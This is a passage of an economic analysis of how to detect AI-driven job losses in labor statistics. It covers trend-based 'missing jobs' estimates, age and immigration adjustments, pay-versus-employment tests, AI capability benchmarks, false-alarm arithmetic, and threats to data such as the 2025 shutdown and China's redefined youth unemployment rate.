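Another approach is to estimate how many jobs there would be if past growth had continued. In November 2026, the Burning Glass Institute, a labor market research group, and RAISE US, co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges*. The report extends the growth of white-collar employment from 2005 to 2019 up to the present, according to Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*. On that path, the United States would have 33.4 million white-collar jobs. It has 31.9 million, so 1.5 million are "missing".

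White-collar employment has actually fallen by less, about 700,000 jobs since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The other 800,000 or so jobs in the estimate are ones that would exist if employment had followed its earlier trend, so the estimate is accurate only if that trend would have continued.

The institute's chief economist, Levanon, has published an estimate twice as large. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, he takes finance, insurance, information, and professional and business services, and projects their 2015–2019 growth forward. He covers somewhat more jobs, but that explains little of the difference, because his 8 percent shortfall would still mean 2.8 million missing jobs if it applied to the 31.9 million. The choice of years probably explains most of the rest. 2015 to 2019 was a steady expansion, while 2005 to 2019 includes the Great Recession, which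 lowers average growth.

Levanon's figures imply that these industries had about 33.4 million jobs at the end of 2019 and 34.5 million in early 2026. Readers can use these totals to recalculate the gap with other growth rates. Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026) reports one for the same industries, an average of 569,000 new jobs a year from 2010 to 2019.

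| Assumed growth after 2019 | Missing jobs in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1.9 percent a year, as in 2015–2019 | 3.0 million |
| 569,000 jobs a year, as in 2010–2019 | 2.4 million |
| 1.5 percent a year | 2.1 million |
| 1.0 percent a year | 1.0 million |
| 0.5 percent a year | about zero |

Growth in all these periods also relied on a labor force that was expanding faster than today's. If there are fewer new workers to hire, part of the gap would have appeared without AI.

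One of Levanon's two reasons for thinking that his gap is real is that it keeps widening, whereas a temporary disturbance would fade. But the gap would also widen every year if the trend line were too steep. If the true growth rate had dropped to 0.5 percent, a line drawn at 1.9 percent would make the gap grow by almost half a million jobs a year, whatever the reason for the slowdown.

His other reason is that, in his view, firms did not over-hire during the pandemic, since employment in these industries had only just returned to his trend line by late 2022. This conclusion depends on the same trend line. If the trend were growth of 1 percent a year, employment at its peak would have been about 800,000 above it, and the fall since then could be firms reversing their over-hiring. But over-hiring can't easily explain the whole gap, because reversing it would bring employment back to the trend,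 not a million jobs below it.

Higher interest rates are another possible cause, which the report mentions along with over-hiring. Banks and mortgage lenders need fewer staff when people borrow less. Tucker's estimate of up to a quarter applies to young workers in exposed industries. If the same fraction applied to all white-collar jobs, which nobody has shown, about 1.1 million of the 1.5 million would still need another explanation.

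Axios reports that output in Levanon's industries has continued to grow since November 2022 while their employment fell by 1.9 percent. This is the best evidence of a structural change, and it doesn't depend on a trend line for jobs. One would expect this pattern if software were doing some of the work, although better management or harder work would also produce it.

*Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* describes the missing workers as people who were never hired. Its vacancy data partly support this. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of advertised jobs was 3 to 8 percent below its 2021–2026 average in the year to June 2026, while the share in the economy as a whole was almost unchanged. But job advertisements are an uncertain guide to hiring, and AI may have made them less reliable by making it easier to post jobs that employers don't urgently need to fill.

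The 1.5 million is also a count of missing white-collar jobs, not of people without work. If everyone who would have held one of those jobs were not working, the employment-population ratio would be about half a percentage point lower, but if they had all found other work, such as in hospitals or construction, the ratio would be unchanged.

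## How can AI's effect be separated from ageing, immigration and choice?

Employment can fall for reasons unrelated to AI. Older people work less than younger ones, emigration removes workers, and some people stop working because they would rather do something else. Arithmetic can remove most of the effect of ageing and some of the effect of immigration. Choice is harder to isolate, because what people choose depends on the jobs available to them.

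### Holding the age structure fixed

Suppose that 70 percent of a country's adults are of prime working age and 80 percent of those have jobs. The other 30 percent are older, and 20 percent of them have jobs. The employment-population ratio is

0.70 × 80 + 0.30 × 20 = 62 percent

Some years later, prime-age people make up 65 percent of adults and older people 35 percent. If each group works as much as before, the ratio is

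0.65 × 80 + 0.35 × 20 = 59 percent

Ageing alone has lowered the ratio by three points, from 62 to 59 percent, with no change in anyone's prospects. If the survey shows 57 percent, only the remaining two points need another explanation. Statisticians call this method age standardization.

The result depends somewhat on which year's figures one holds fixed. If the extra two points come from prime-age employment falling to 76.9 percent, the same fall would have lowered the overall rate by 2.2 points under the old age mix, leaving 2.8 for ageing instead of 3. In real data the difference can be larger. Krueger (2017), in *Where Have All the Workers Gone?*, divided Americans into 16 groups by age and sex to explain why participation fell from 67.1 percent in 1997 to 62.8 percent in early 2017. The changing mix of these groups accounts for 65 percent of the fall if he weights each group's change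 in participation by its 1997 population share, and 88 percent if he uses 2017 shares.

A small remainder can also hide large changes that cancel out. In the example, prime-age employment could have dropped to 74 percent while employment among older people rose to about 25 percent, and the total would still be 57. Abraham and Kearney (2020), in *Explaining the Decline in the US Employment-to-Population Ratio*, found that the ratio fell by 3.8 points between 1999 and 2018, and that changes in the mix of ages and sexes alone would have lowered it by 3.8 points. The other changes nearly cancelled out. Falling employment among people aged 16 to 54 lowered the ratio by 2.7 points, while rising employment among people aged 55 and over raised it by 1.6 points, and the shift of population toward groups whose employment was rising raised it by another 1.0.

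Participation in a broad age group can also fall because the group itself is getting older. According to EconoTimes' *Shrinking U.S. Labor Force Blunts Weak-Hiring Recession Signal* (2026), participation among Americans aged 55 and over fell from 38.0 to 36.9 percent in the year to September 2026. This could reflect older workers giving up, ageing within the group, or both. In Abraham and Kearney's data, 63 percent of people aged 55 to 64 had jobs in 2018, compared with 19 percent of those aged 65 and over. At those rates, each percentage point of the group that shifts from the younger range to the older lowers the group's employment rate by 0.44 points. The new population controls of January 2026 also added many women over 65 to the group all at once.

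The prime-age employment-population ratio, which Berger uses, removes most of the effect of ageing. Employ America's *Estimating Implied Breakeven Nonfarm Payroll Growth Using the Household Survey* (2026) reports that the ratio was 80.7 percent in March 2026, the same as in November and as its average for 2024. This is good evidence that work among prime-age Americans as a whole has not declined so far.

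Standardization compares today's employment rates with past ones, so it can miss a loss when a group's rate would otherwise have risen. Krueger found that if the trends of 1997–2006 had continued, participation among women aged 55 to 64 would have risen by 9 percentage points over the next decade. Instead it hardly changed, so standardization would show no loss for these women, while a comparison with the trend would show a large one. That comparison is only as reliable as the trend, and estimates of "missing" white-collar jobs have the same weakness.

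### Taking out immigration

Immigration mainly changes the number of workers, and has less effect on the share of adults who work. Brookings' *Macroeconomic implications of immigration flows, 2025–2028* (2026), by Wendy Edelberg, Stan Veuger and Tara Watson, estimates that more people left the United States than arrived in 2025, and projects a larger net outflow for 2026. Hong (2026), in *Trump succeeds at something no president has since 1918*, and Gooding (2026), in *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans*, report the figures from the December update:

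| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 4.7 million | 2.6 million | 1.8 to 2.2 million |
| Exits | 2.5 million | 2.6 to 2.8 million | 2.5 to 2.7 million |
| Net migration | about +2.2 million | −260,000 to −70,000 | −890,000 to −340,000 |

At the midpoint estimate for 2026, 615,000 more people would leave the United States than arrive. Births would exceed deaths by about 500,000, so the population would shrink by about 115,000 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. population could shrink this year for the first time*).

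The effect on employment depends on how many of the migrants work. The Economic Policy Institute's *U.S.-born labor force will shrink over the next decade* puts the share of immigrants aged 20 to 64 at 75 to 80 percent. If three-quarters of the 615,000 are in that age range and three-quarters of those have jobs, the country loses about 350,000 workers. Based on the October 2026 counts, the migrants' departure would lower the employment-population ratio by less than 0.03 percentage points. If 350,000 residents lost their jobs and stayed, the ratio would fall by about 0.13 points. So when immigration is changing, a fall in the number of workers is weak evidence of lost work, and a fall in the ratio is much better evidence. Statisticians can improve the ratio further by holding the population's mix of birth countries fixed as well as its mix of ages.

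Analysts who follow payroll totals need a different correction, breakeven employment growth, which is the number of jobs the economy must add each month to keep the unemployment rate steady. Hong reports that the Brookings estimate has dropped from about 190,000 in 2024 to between 15,000 and 30,000 in 2026. Lower immigration can explain most of the drop. Annual net migration fell by about 2.8 million, which on the same assumptions means roughly 130,000 fewer workers a month.

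Other estimates of the job growth needed to keep unemployment steady vary widely. *Hiring Has Stalled. Why Is Unemployment Falling?* (Wolfers, 2026) lists 77,000 jobs a month from the Kansas City Fed, 5,000 from Federal Reserve Board staff and a slightly negative number from the Dallas Fed. EconoTimes gives average job growth of 41,000 a month in the year to September 2026. Over the year, that is about 430,000 jobs too few by the highest of these estimates and about 430,000 more than necessary by the Board staff's. With estimates this far apart, a loss of 400,000 jobs to AI would be hard to detect in payroll totals. The Chicago Fed attributes much of the uncertainty to estimates of the working-age population, which were a very stable part of the calculation until 2020.

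The job growth needed also depends on which measure is to be held steady. Weller (2026), in *2026 U.S. Job Growth Has Lagged Far Behind Optimal Levels*, calculates that the economy needs about 97,000 new jobs a month to keep the employment-population ratio from falling. Holding the unemployment rate steady takes fewer, partly because retirements lower the employment-population ratio but hardly affect the unemployment rate.

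Survey weights also complicate comparisons between immigrants and people born in the country. The National Foundation for American Policy's *U.S. Labor Force Analysis* (2026) finds that the household survey's weights on Hispanic respondents rose by 8.1 percent during 2025, for both the US-born and the foreign-born. Suppose the population controls assume 1,000 Hispanic adults in a town, half of them born in the United States. If 100 of the immigrants leave and the controls don't change, the survey weights the remaining 900 adults to represent 1,000. The estimated number of US-born Hispanic adults rises from 500 to 556, even though their actual number and employment haven't changed. The estimated number with jobs rises in proportion, so their employment rate stays the same.

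Gooding cites studies from the right-leaning Center for Immigration Studies, which argues that immigration enforcement may be helping US-born workers find jobs. A higher employment rate among the US-born would support that claim much better than a higher number of US-born workers. Wolfers objects that immigrants also create jobs by spending money, so their departure doesn't simply free up the jobs they held.

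Immigration and automation may also affect each other. EconoTimes notes that firms can turn to technology when their supply of workers grows slowly. If a farm buys a robot because it can't find pickers, immigration policy and the robot both explain why it employs fewer people, and dividing the loss between them requires further assumptions. Brown notes that employers in construction and elder care already report shortages, and AI may do little to relieve them. Comparing these occupations with office work should help separate the two causes, though some office jobs also depend on immigrants.

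### The dispute over prime-age men

Ageing and immigration can't explain why American men aged 25 to 54 have been leaving the labor force for decades. In the 1950s about 97 percent of them worked or were looking for work, according to Quartz's *Nearly half of working-age American men*. Krueger's figures imply about 92 percent in 1997 and 89 percent in early 2017. The decline started too early for AI to have caused it, but economists have studied it closely, and their disagreements show how hard it is to tell whether people can't find work or don't want it.

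Abraham and Kearney reviewed research on why employment fell within age groups from 1999 to 2018, among both women and men, and ranked the causes. Weaker demand for workers came first, especially because of Chinese imports and industrial robots. Disability insurance came next, with a smaller but still significant effect, and minimum wages and prison records contributed modestly. They could not reach clear conclusions about opioids, video games, child care or changing attitudes to work. Differences by education fit this ranking. Among men aged 25 to 34, the share with jobs fell from 89.2 to 82.3 percent for those with only a high school diploma and from 93.3 to 91.0 percent for college graduates.

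Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions whether disability insurance belongs on the list of causes, because rising claims may instead result from lost work. Abraham and Kearney partly concede this and warn that the causes cannot be separated, since fewer workers displaced by trade would have left the labor force if disability benefits had not existed.

Nicholas Eberstadt, a political economist at the American Enterprise Institute, gives withdrawal a much larger role. In his book *Men Without Work* (2016), he counted about 7 million prime-age men who were neither working nor looking for work. Their share of all prime-age men had grown at an almost constant rate since the mid-1960s, through booms and recessions. If a lack of jobs were the main reason, one would expect the share to grow faster in recessions and more slowly in booms. He therefore looks to benefits, criminal records and a weaker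 expectation that men should work for an explanation.

The steadiness of the decline is good evidence against recessions as the cause, but a slow fall in demand for men without degrees would also produce a nearly straight line. Withdrawal and weak demand can also act in sequence. Equitable Growth's *The Prime-Age Men Missing from the Labor Force* describes a vicious cycle in which men drop out, perhaps because of their health, and fall into habits that make them less and less able to return. The reason a man is still out of work ten years later may then be quite different from the reason he left.

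Krueger emphasizes health. About half of the prime-age men outside the labor force may have a serious condition that makes it hard to work, and nearly half take pain medication on any given day. In a follow-up survey, 40 percent said pain kept them from a full-time job they were qualified for. He also found that participation fell more in counties where doctors prescribed more opioids, even after accounting for manufacturing's share of local jobs.

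Opioids explain an uncertain share of the decline. Brookings' *Where have all the workers gone?*, a summary of Krueger's paper, says that growth in opioid prescriptions could account for about 43 percent of the fall in men's participation from 1999 to 2015. Axios' *To get prime-age men back to work, get them off opioids* (2017) put opioids' contribution at a fifth. Krueger says it is unclear whether the correlation between prescriptions and participation is causal. Losing a job can damage a man's health and lead him to painkillers, and places with bad jobs may also have more injuries.

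The best-known argument about leisure concerns slightly younger men. Aguiar, Bils and colleagues used time diaries to test whether better video games had made men aged 21 to 30 less willing to work (*Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, 2020). Between 2004–2007 and 2014–2017, these men increased their recreational computer use by 60 percent, or 2.7 hours a week. Some of that increase would have happened without better games, because people who lose work hours have more time to fill.

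Aguiar and colleagues separated the effect of having more free time from the effect of games and computers becoming more attractive by looking at how young men spent extra free time when local job markets were bad. A 1 percent increase in leisure came with about 2.5 percent more computer time. At that rate, the growth in young men's total leisure explains 22 points of the 60 percent rise in their computer use, and the other 38 points come from games and computers becoming more attractive. They estimate that this greater appeal reduced young men's working hours by 2.2 percent, nearly half of the decline since 2004. It had no such effect on older men.

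The estimate depends on several assumptions, for instance that bad local job markets don't change how much people enjoy games compared with other pastimes. In an earlier version, Aguiar and colleagues estimated that games explained between 38 and 79 percent of the gap between younger and older men's lost hours. They don't claim that games caused the job losses of the Great Recession, and they don't rule out weaker demand as another cause. Still, the diaries are fairly convincing evidence that games became more attractive, because computer time grew by more than total leisure did.

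These explanations overlap. All of them would apply to a furniture worker who loses his job to imports, takes pills for his back, claims disability benefits and plays games all afternoon.

### What pay and employment reveal together

Pay can help distinguish falling demand for workers from people choosing not to work, which employment figures alone can't do. If employers need fewer workers, employment and pay should both fall. If people withdraw by choice, employment falls while pay rises, because employers have to compete for the workers who remain.

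Abraham and Kearney apply this test using work by the economist Robert Moffitt. From 1999 to 2007, falling wages could explain much of the decline in employment among men, married women, and unmarried women without children, which suggests weak demand for labor. Unmarried women with children were the exception, because their wages rose while their employment fell.

The size of the changes in pay and hours matters as well as their direction. Suppose that young men's pay falls by 2 percent and their hours by 10 percent. If people normally work 0.5 percent less when pay falls by 1 percent, lower pay explains only a 1 percent fall in hours. In a 2016 draft, Aguiar and colleagues found that hours had fallen by more than people's usual response to lower pay could explain. That suggests men had become less willing to work at any given wage, but it could also mean that employers offered too few jobs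 at the going wage for all the men who wanted one.

AI complicates the test because it can produce any of the four combinations:

| Pay | Employment | Usual reading | How AI could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| falls | falls | employers need fewer workers | AI takes over much of the work |
| rises | falls | people withdraw | AI takes over the simple tasks, so fewer people qualify |
| falls | rises | more people want the work | AI takes over the expert tasks, so more people qualify |
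| rises | rises | employers need more workers | AI makes the service cheaper and customers buy much more |

*Beyond Job Displacement*, by Autor and Thompson, is the source for the second and third rows. It compares two occupations that seemed likely to disappear when offices got computers. Over about 40 years, accounting clerks' wages rose 39 percent and their employment fell 32 percent, while inventory clerks' wages fell 13 percent and their employment grew 175 percent. Software took over the accounting clerks' filing and basic arithmetic and left them the difficult problems, so fewer people could do the job. Scanners and inventory software took over the tracking and pricing that had required training and left the inventory clerks to count and stock shelves, which many more people could do.

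Autor and Thompson found the same pattern in 303 occupations between 1980 and 2018. They measured the expertise a task requires by how specialized the words in its description are. When an occupation's expertise requirements rose by one standard deviation, its wages rose by 18 percent, and employment tended to fall. By contrast, occupations whose number of tasks fell tended to lose both pay and jobs, as in the usual account of automation.

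Expertise is probably not the whole explanation for the two kinds of clerk. Online shopping created a great deal of warehouse work, so employers would have needed more inventory clerks even if the job had stayed as difficult as before. But the framework is a strong reason not to treat rising pay as proof of choice. If AI writes routine code and leaves the design of systems to people, software firms may employ fewer programmers and pay them more. On the usual reading, programmers would seem to have walked away from good jobs, when in fact the junior ones no longer qualified. (Average pay would also rise simply because low-paid juniors had dropped out of it.)

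Total pay, which is wages multiplied by employment, is a useful supplement. Accounting clerks' total pay fell by about 5 percent (1.39 × 0.68 = 0.95), although each clerk had become more valuable. Inventory clerks' total pay more than doubled.

Immigration is another exception, because when immigrants leave, employment falls and pay may rise without any resident having decided to stop working. In the United States, pay for people who stay in their jobs has been rising more slowly than prices, which suggests that a shortage of workers is not the main force at the moment. However, departing immigrants also take their spending with them, which weakens the upward pressure on pay.

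Wages may also hold steady when demand for labor falls, because a minimum wage sets a floor and employers often prefer layoffs to pay cuts. Employment then drops while the remaining workers' pay stays the same, so the test is inconclusive.

Finally, a person can leave work both by choice and because demand for their skills has fallen. Suppose a typist earned $28 an hour until software took over most of her work, and the only job she can now find pays $15. She turns it down and stays at home, but she would still be working if employers valued her skill as before. A measure of economic relevance should therefore count her as displaced, unlike a man who quits an unchanged job because he has inherited a house.

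### Data that would tell the cases apart

Several kinds of evidence would separate people like the typist from people like the heir:

| Evidence | If employers need fewer workers | If people withdraw by choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants per vacancy | more | fewer |
| Pay offered to new hires for the same tasks | falls | rises |
| Lowest pay that jobless people would accept | steady or falling | rises |
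| Order of events | job loss or a pay cut comes before the benefit claim or illness | the claim, illness or change of plans comes first |

Data on vacancies and pay offers are the easiest to collect, because employers and job sites already have them. Finding out the lowest pay people would accept requires a survey. Interviewers should ask both before and after people lose their jobs, since someone who has been out of work for two years may have adjusted to it. To establish the order of events, researchers would need to link payroll records to health and benefit records. The linked records could show whether the men in Krueger's data took painkillers before they stopped working, though an injury can also develop slowly over years in a job.

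To test Autor and Thompson's explanation, researchers would also need to know which tasks AI had taken over and track the same people's pay over time. If experienced programmers got raises while their former junior colleagues applied for programming jobs without success, rising requirements would be a better explanation than choice. Better counts of people entering and leaving the country would narrow the range of breakeven estimates, and records of who had left would keep researchers from mistaking emigrants for people who had given up on work.

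Graduates who have never had a job are the hardest case, because they have no earlier pay or job loss to examine. Researchers could still ask them how many jobs they applied for and what pay they would have accepted, then compare their answers with those of earlier classes at the same age. If a new class wanted work just as much but received fewer offers, its low employment would be hard to attribute to choice.

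## How early could these indicators give warning, and how could they fail?

Suppose a firm employs 1,000 clerks, of whom 100 leave each year and 100 new ones arrive. If software reduces the need for clerks and the firm halves its hiring, the number of new hires drops by 50 percent at once. A year later the firm still has 950 clerks, only 5 percent fewer. Counting hires would therefore show the change long before counting employees would, but hiring also reacts to every rise in interest rates. Most of the candidate indicators involve a similar trade-off between an early signal and a reliable one:

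| Indicator | What it covers | Delay | Noise | Main false alarm | Main blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | jobless people who are searching | about 3 weeks | monthly changes below about 0.2 points | recession | people who stop searching or never start |
| U-5 | also people who searched in the past year | about 3 weeks | same sample as above | recession | people who gave up over a year ago |
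| Employment-population ratio | all adults in households | about 3 weeks | changes below about 0.3 points | ageing, new population controls | shorter hours, prisoners |
| Young workers in exposed jobs | non-entry | weeks to 9 months | gap of 2 to 13 points, depending on the source | general hiring freeze | what the people not hired are doing |
| Earnings per adult | employment, hours and pay together | 4 months to 2 years | little sampling error | employees becoming contractors | emigrants |
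| Cohort earnings share | a whole school-leaving class | the same, once the class is old enough | little sampling error | longer studies | older workers |
| Disability claims | one route out of the labor force | months or years after a job loss | little sampling error | changed rules | people living on savings or relatives |
| Labor share | pay compared with all income | 1 to 2 months | revisions of about 0.4 points | rising profit margins | large raises for a few people |
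| Quits rate | workers' confidence | about a month | a sample of employers | recession | people without jobs |
| Remote Labor Index | what AI can do | almost none | about 6 points either way | abilities that firms don't use | physical work, work with people |

Some linked data arrive even later than the table suggests. On November 5, 2026, the Census Bureau released 2024 data on where employees live and work, according to Newsroom America's *Census Bureau to Host Webinar on Modernizing the Current Population Survey* (2026).

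Fast publication doesn't guarantee an early warning either. If the United States lost 55,000 jobs a month and nothing else changed, the employment-population ratio would fall by 0.02 percentage points a month. If analysts couldn't distinguish a fall smaller than 0.33 points from noise, they would have to wait about 17 months, by which time 900,000 jobs would be gone. Averaging several months would shorten the wait, but the comparison would probably still span a January change in the population controls.

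### Measures of what AI can do

Tests of AI systems might give an earlier warning, because a firm can't hand a whole job to software that can't do it. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, bought or commissioned samples of freelancers' work and assembled 240 projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the averages were 28.9 hours and $633.

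An AI agent receives the same brief and files as the freelancer. Trained evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The automation rate is the percentage of projects that pass. In October 2025, the best agent's rate was 2.5 percent. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3 percent for the model of that name and between 17.9 and 21.3 percent for three other models.

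Sampling error can't explain a rise of that size. Scores come from 230 projects, so a score of 41 percent is uncertain by about 6 points in either direction. Mazeika and colleagues keep the projects private so that developers can't train on them.

But a high score need not mean that freelancers are losing work. Clients don't know in advance which projects the AI will get right, so someone has to check each result. If the AI itself costs almost nothing, trying it first saves money only if

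cost of checking < automation rate × freelancer's price

When AI succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects, trying it on a project at the average price of $633 was worthwhile only if checking the result cost less than $16. At a success rate of 41.3 percent, the check can cost up to $261. If a check costs $100, AI isn't worth trying until it succeeds on about 16 percent of projects. Freelancers could therefore keep nearly all of their work while AI's success rate rose from 2 to 15 percent, then lose a lot of it within a few months.

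Lower prices can also bring in more orders. If AI does 41 percent of projects but total orders rise 70 percent, people still do about as many projects as before (0.59 × 1.7 ≈ 1.0). Liability, licensing rules and customers who prefer a person can slow adoption further.

The projects are also narrower than most jobs. They cover 23 of the 64 categories of work on the freelance platform Upwork. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require dealing with people, and work whose results take time to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Each project comes with a complete brief, whereas many employees spend much of their week working out what needs to be done.

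The automation rate counts projects without weighting them by price. Suppose AI can do two $100 projects for $5 each but fails at an $800 project. It has automated two-thirds of the projects, but the total cost falls by only 19 percent, from $1,000 to $810. Mazeika and colleagues call this percentage drop in cost "autoflation", and it's probably a better guide to how much paid work is at risk.

AI can also displace workers before it can do whole projects. A firm can hire fewer juniors because AI helps its seniors work faster, or because managers expect better software next year. In ADP's payroll data, the employment gap for young workers in exposed occupations had already reached 15 percent by July 2025. Three months later, the best AI agent still failed more than 97 percent of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. If AI caused even part of that gap, the index would have given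 its warning too late.

A test score is therefore weak evidence that people are losing work now. It is more useful for judging how likely a real decline is, and so how seriously to take a warning sign in the employment data.

### How many alarms would be right?

Suppose a lasting decline in the need for human work begins in 5 percent of years, and an indicator raises an alarm in 90 percent of those years and in 10 percent of all other years. Over 1,000 years, a decline begins in 50, and the indicator raises an alarm in 45 of them. It also raises 95 false alarms in the other 950 years. Only 45 of the 140 alarms are right, or about one in three.

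The 5 percent is an assumption, and there is no long record of such declines to estimate it from. If the chance of a decline were 20 percent a year, 69 percent of alarms from the same indicator would be right. So two people can agree about the quality of the data showing a fall in hiring and still disagree about whether it is a false alarm, because one expects much more from AI.

Adding a second indicator with the same error rates gives these results for the original 1,000 years:

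| When to act | Real declines caught, of 50 | False alarms | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One indicator raises an alarm | 45 | 95 | 32 percent |
| Both of two independent indicators do | 40.5 | 9.5 | 81 percent |
| Either of two independent indicators does | 49.5 | 180.5 | 22 percent |
| Both do, but the second repeats half of the first one's false alarms | 40.5 | 47.5 | 46 percent |

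Waiting for both indicators to signal a decline removes nine-tenths of the false alarms but nearly doubles the number of missed declines, from 5 to 9.5. It also delays the warning until the slower indicator is available. If payroll data arrive within weeks but linked tax records take two years, the joint warning takes two years.

The best rule depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. With these numbers, waiting for both indicators does the least harm on average if a missed decline is less than 19 times as harmful as a false alarm, and acting on either does the least if it is more than 19 times as harmful. A government could therefore respond to a single alarm with something inexpensive, such as a special survey of school leavers, and wait for both before rebuilding its tax system.

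The 81 percent figure assumes that a false alarm in one indicator doesn't make a false alarm in the other more likely. Indicators from the same survey don't meet this condition. The participation rate, the employment-population ratio and paid hours per adult all use the same households and the same weights. In January 2026 new population controls lowered the first two on the same day, so anyone who treated them as independent evidence would have counted one revision twice.

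Even indicators from different sources can give false alarms at the same time, because a recession reduces hiring, quits and employment together. A better pair might be the labor share and young people's employment in payroll records. Profits usually fall faster than pay early in a recession, which tends to raise the labor share. If both fell together for several years, a recession would be an unlikely explanation.

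### The missing month

The household survey's measures can also disappear together. The US government shut down from October 1 to November 12, 2025, and the Census Bureau interviewed nobody for the October survey. Employers could look up their October payrolls afterward, but the household survey asks what people were doing in a particular week, and the Bureau did not try to collect the answers later. The United States therefore has no unemployment rate, participation rate or U-5 for that month. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, reports that this had never happened before.

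The shutdown also damaged the November survey. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Current Population Survey*, a quarter of the households in the November sample were new to the survey, twice the usual proportion. First interviews take longer and usually require a visit. The response rate fell to a record low, and the unemployment rate had to change by 0.26 percentage points to be statistically significant, compared with 0.21 in September. Nobody can measure how many unemployed people gave up looking for work between September and October, or between October and November.

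One missing month makes little difference when measuring a decline that lasts ten years. If a sudden change had begun that autumn, however, the gap would have been serious, and payroll records from private companies would have been among the few monthly data still available.

### The dismissal of the statistics commissioner

On August 1, 2025, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported a gain of 73,000 jobs in July and lowered its estimates of job gains in May and June by a combined 258,000, according to ANI's *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner, citing rigged jobs' numbers*. President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day and accused her, without evidence, of manipulating the numbers.

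Mutikani reports no evidence of manipulation since then either. The Bureau has continued to publish bad news, including months of job losses. When it canceled the October 2025 jobs report, McEntarfer herself wrote that there was "no conspiracy here, folks" and blamed the shutdown (quoted in Fortune, 2025). In August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto, a career economist at the Bureau, as her successor, hours after the Bureau published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal.

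Employment figures can become less useful even if no one manipulates them. Revisions make an estimate more accurate as late answers arrive, so punishing an agency for them gives it a reason to revise less or publish later. A real decline in employment may also convince hardly anyone if half the country assumes that a commissioner who fears for her job has made the figures look better, and the other half assumes that a hostile one has made them look worse.

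Loss of staff is a slower problem. Mutikani reports that more than a third of the Bureau's senior positions were vacant at the start of 2026, after years of low funding under both parties and then a year of mass layoffs and resignations. Most of the jobs it has since advertised are entry-level. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change in methods and that the Bureau would announce it in advance. Former commissioner Erica Groshen welcomed his appointment but fears that the government will strip statisticians of job protections under a plan that covers an estimated 50,000 federal employees.

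### China's new youth unemployment rate

China suspended an unwelcome youth unemployment statistic and then redefined it. The urban unemployment rate for people aged 16 to 24 reached a record 21.3 percent in June 2023. In August, the National Bureau of Statistics stopped publishing the rate, saying it needed to "further improve and optimise" its survey (Hong Kong Free Press, 2023). One question it wanted to study was how to treat students who look for work before they graduate (Gordon, 2023).

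When publication of the rate resumed in January 2024, it excluded students and stood at 14.9 percent for December. The statistics bureau argued that excluding students better reflected the situation of young people entering society, and that students should concentrate on their studies. Newsday (2024) reports the bureau's figure of 62 million students, more than 60 percent of the age group.

Excluding students from the unemployment rate is reasonable because a student who wants a weekend job is in a different position from a graduate who can't find a career. But in Bloomberg's *China Says Youth Jobless Rate Excluding Students Was 14.9%* (2024), economists say the new number is hard to judge without past figures calculated in the same way. The change in definition alone could have produced the whole fall from 21.3 percent. Suppose 213 of 1,000 young people in the labor force are unemployed.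 If 100 of the 1,000 are students and 79 of those students are unemployed, removing the students leaves 134 unemployed out of 900, or 14.9 percent. A 79 percent unemployment rate among students is high, so the job market may also have improved, but the published figures don't show how much. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics avoided this problem in January 2026 by calculating its December figures with both the old and new methods.

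The new definition also works poorly for measuring non-entry. A graduate who can't find a job and enrolls for a master's degree is excluded from the Chinese rate altogether, even if she applies for jobs every week.

Redefining an indicator also shortens the period over which its values can be compared. In September 2026, *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) reported on the August rate, which *Çin'de 16-24 yaş grubunda genç işsizlik oranı eylülde yüzde 18'e geriledi* (Haberler, 2026) puts at 18.9 percent. That rate was a record only for the series that excludes students, so comparing it with the 2023 rate can't show whether young Chinese people were worse off than in 2023.

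### The end of the horse count

People sometimes compare workers whom AI might replace with the horses that tractors replaced, and add that the US government eventually stopped counting the horses. Government records largely support this story. The USDA blog post *Digitizing Our Agricultural History; 77 Years of Annual Statistics Now Online* (2013) gives totals of 18.7 million horses and mules in 1930 and 3.1 million in 1960, and gives 1960 as the end of the series. USDA's *Livestock and Poultry Inventory* (1961) lists annual figures up to January 1, 1960, when farms still had 3,089,000 of them.

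Only the annual series ended, however. The census of agriculture, taken about every five years, has no horse figures for 1964 but has them again from 1969. USDA's *Equine 2005 Part II* (2007) confirms that the department still had no regular program for estimating horse numbers like the ones for other livestock.

The annual count covered most of the decline, continuing until nearly nine-tenths of the 25 million horses and mules of 1920 had gone, but it did not capture the recovery. The number of horses and ponies on farms rose from 1.6 million in 1974 to 3.6 million in 2002, and a special survey in the late 1990s found another 2 million horses and similar animals that were not on farms. *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population* (Kilby, 2007) explains that horses no longer mattered enough to the nation for the government to watch them closely, and that farm surveys missed the ones people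 kept for pleasure.

Prices would have been misleading, because the average value of horses and mules doubled between 1955 and 1960, from $56 to $113, while their number fell by 28 percent. The average value of cattle rose by only 55 percent. Some of the increase for horses and mules may have occurred because farmers got rid of their cheapest work animals first.

A government is unlikely to stop counting people, because they vote. It could more easily stop collecting some details about them, for instance by cutting the survey questions about why someone isn't looking for work.

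### When an indicator becomes a target

An indicator can also fail because a government tries to improve the number. This is an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. China's targets for 2026 include an urban unemployment rate of around 5.5 percent and more than 12 million new urban jobs, according to Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026). The October rate was 5.1 percent. Officials whose careers depend on a target have a reason to prefer whatever improves the number with the least effort, though meeting the target is not evidence of cheating.

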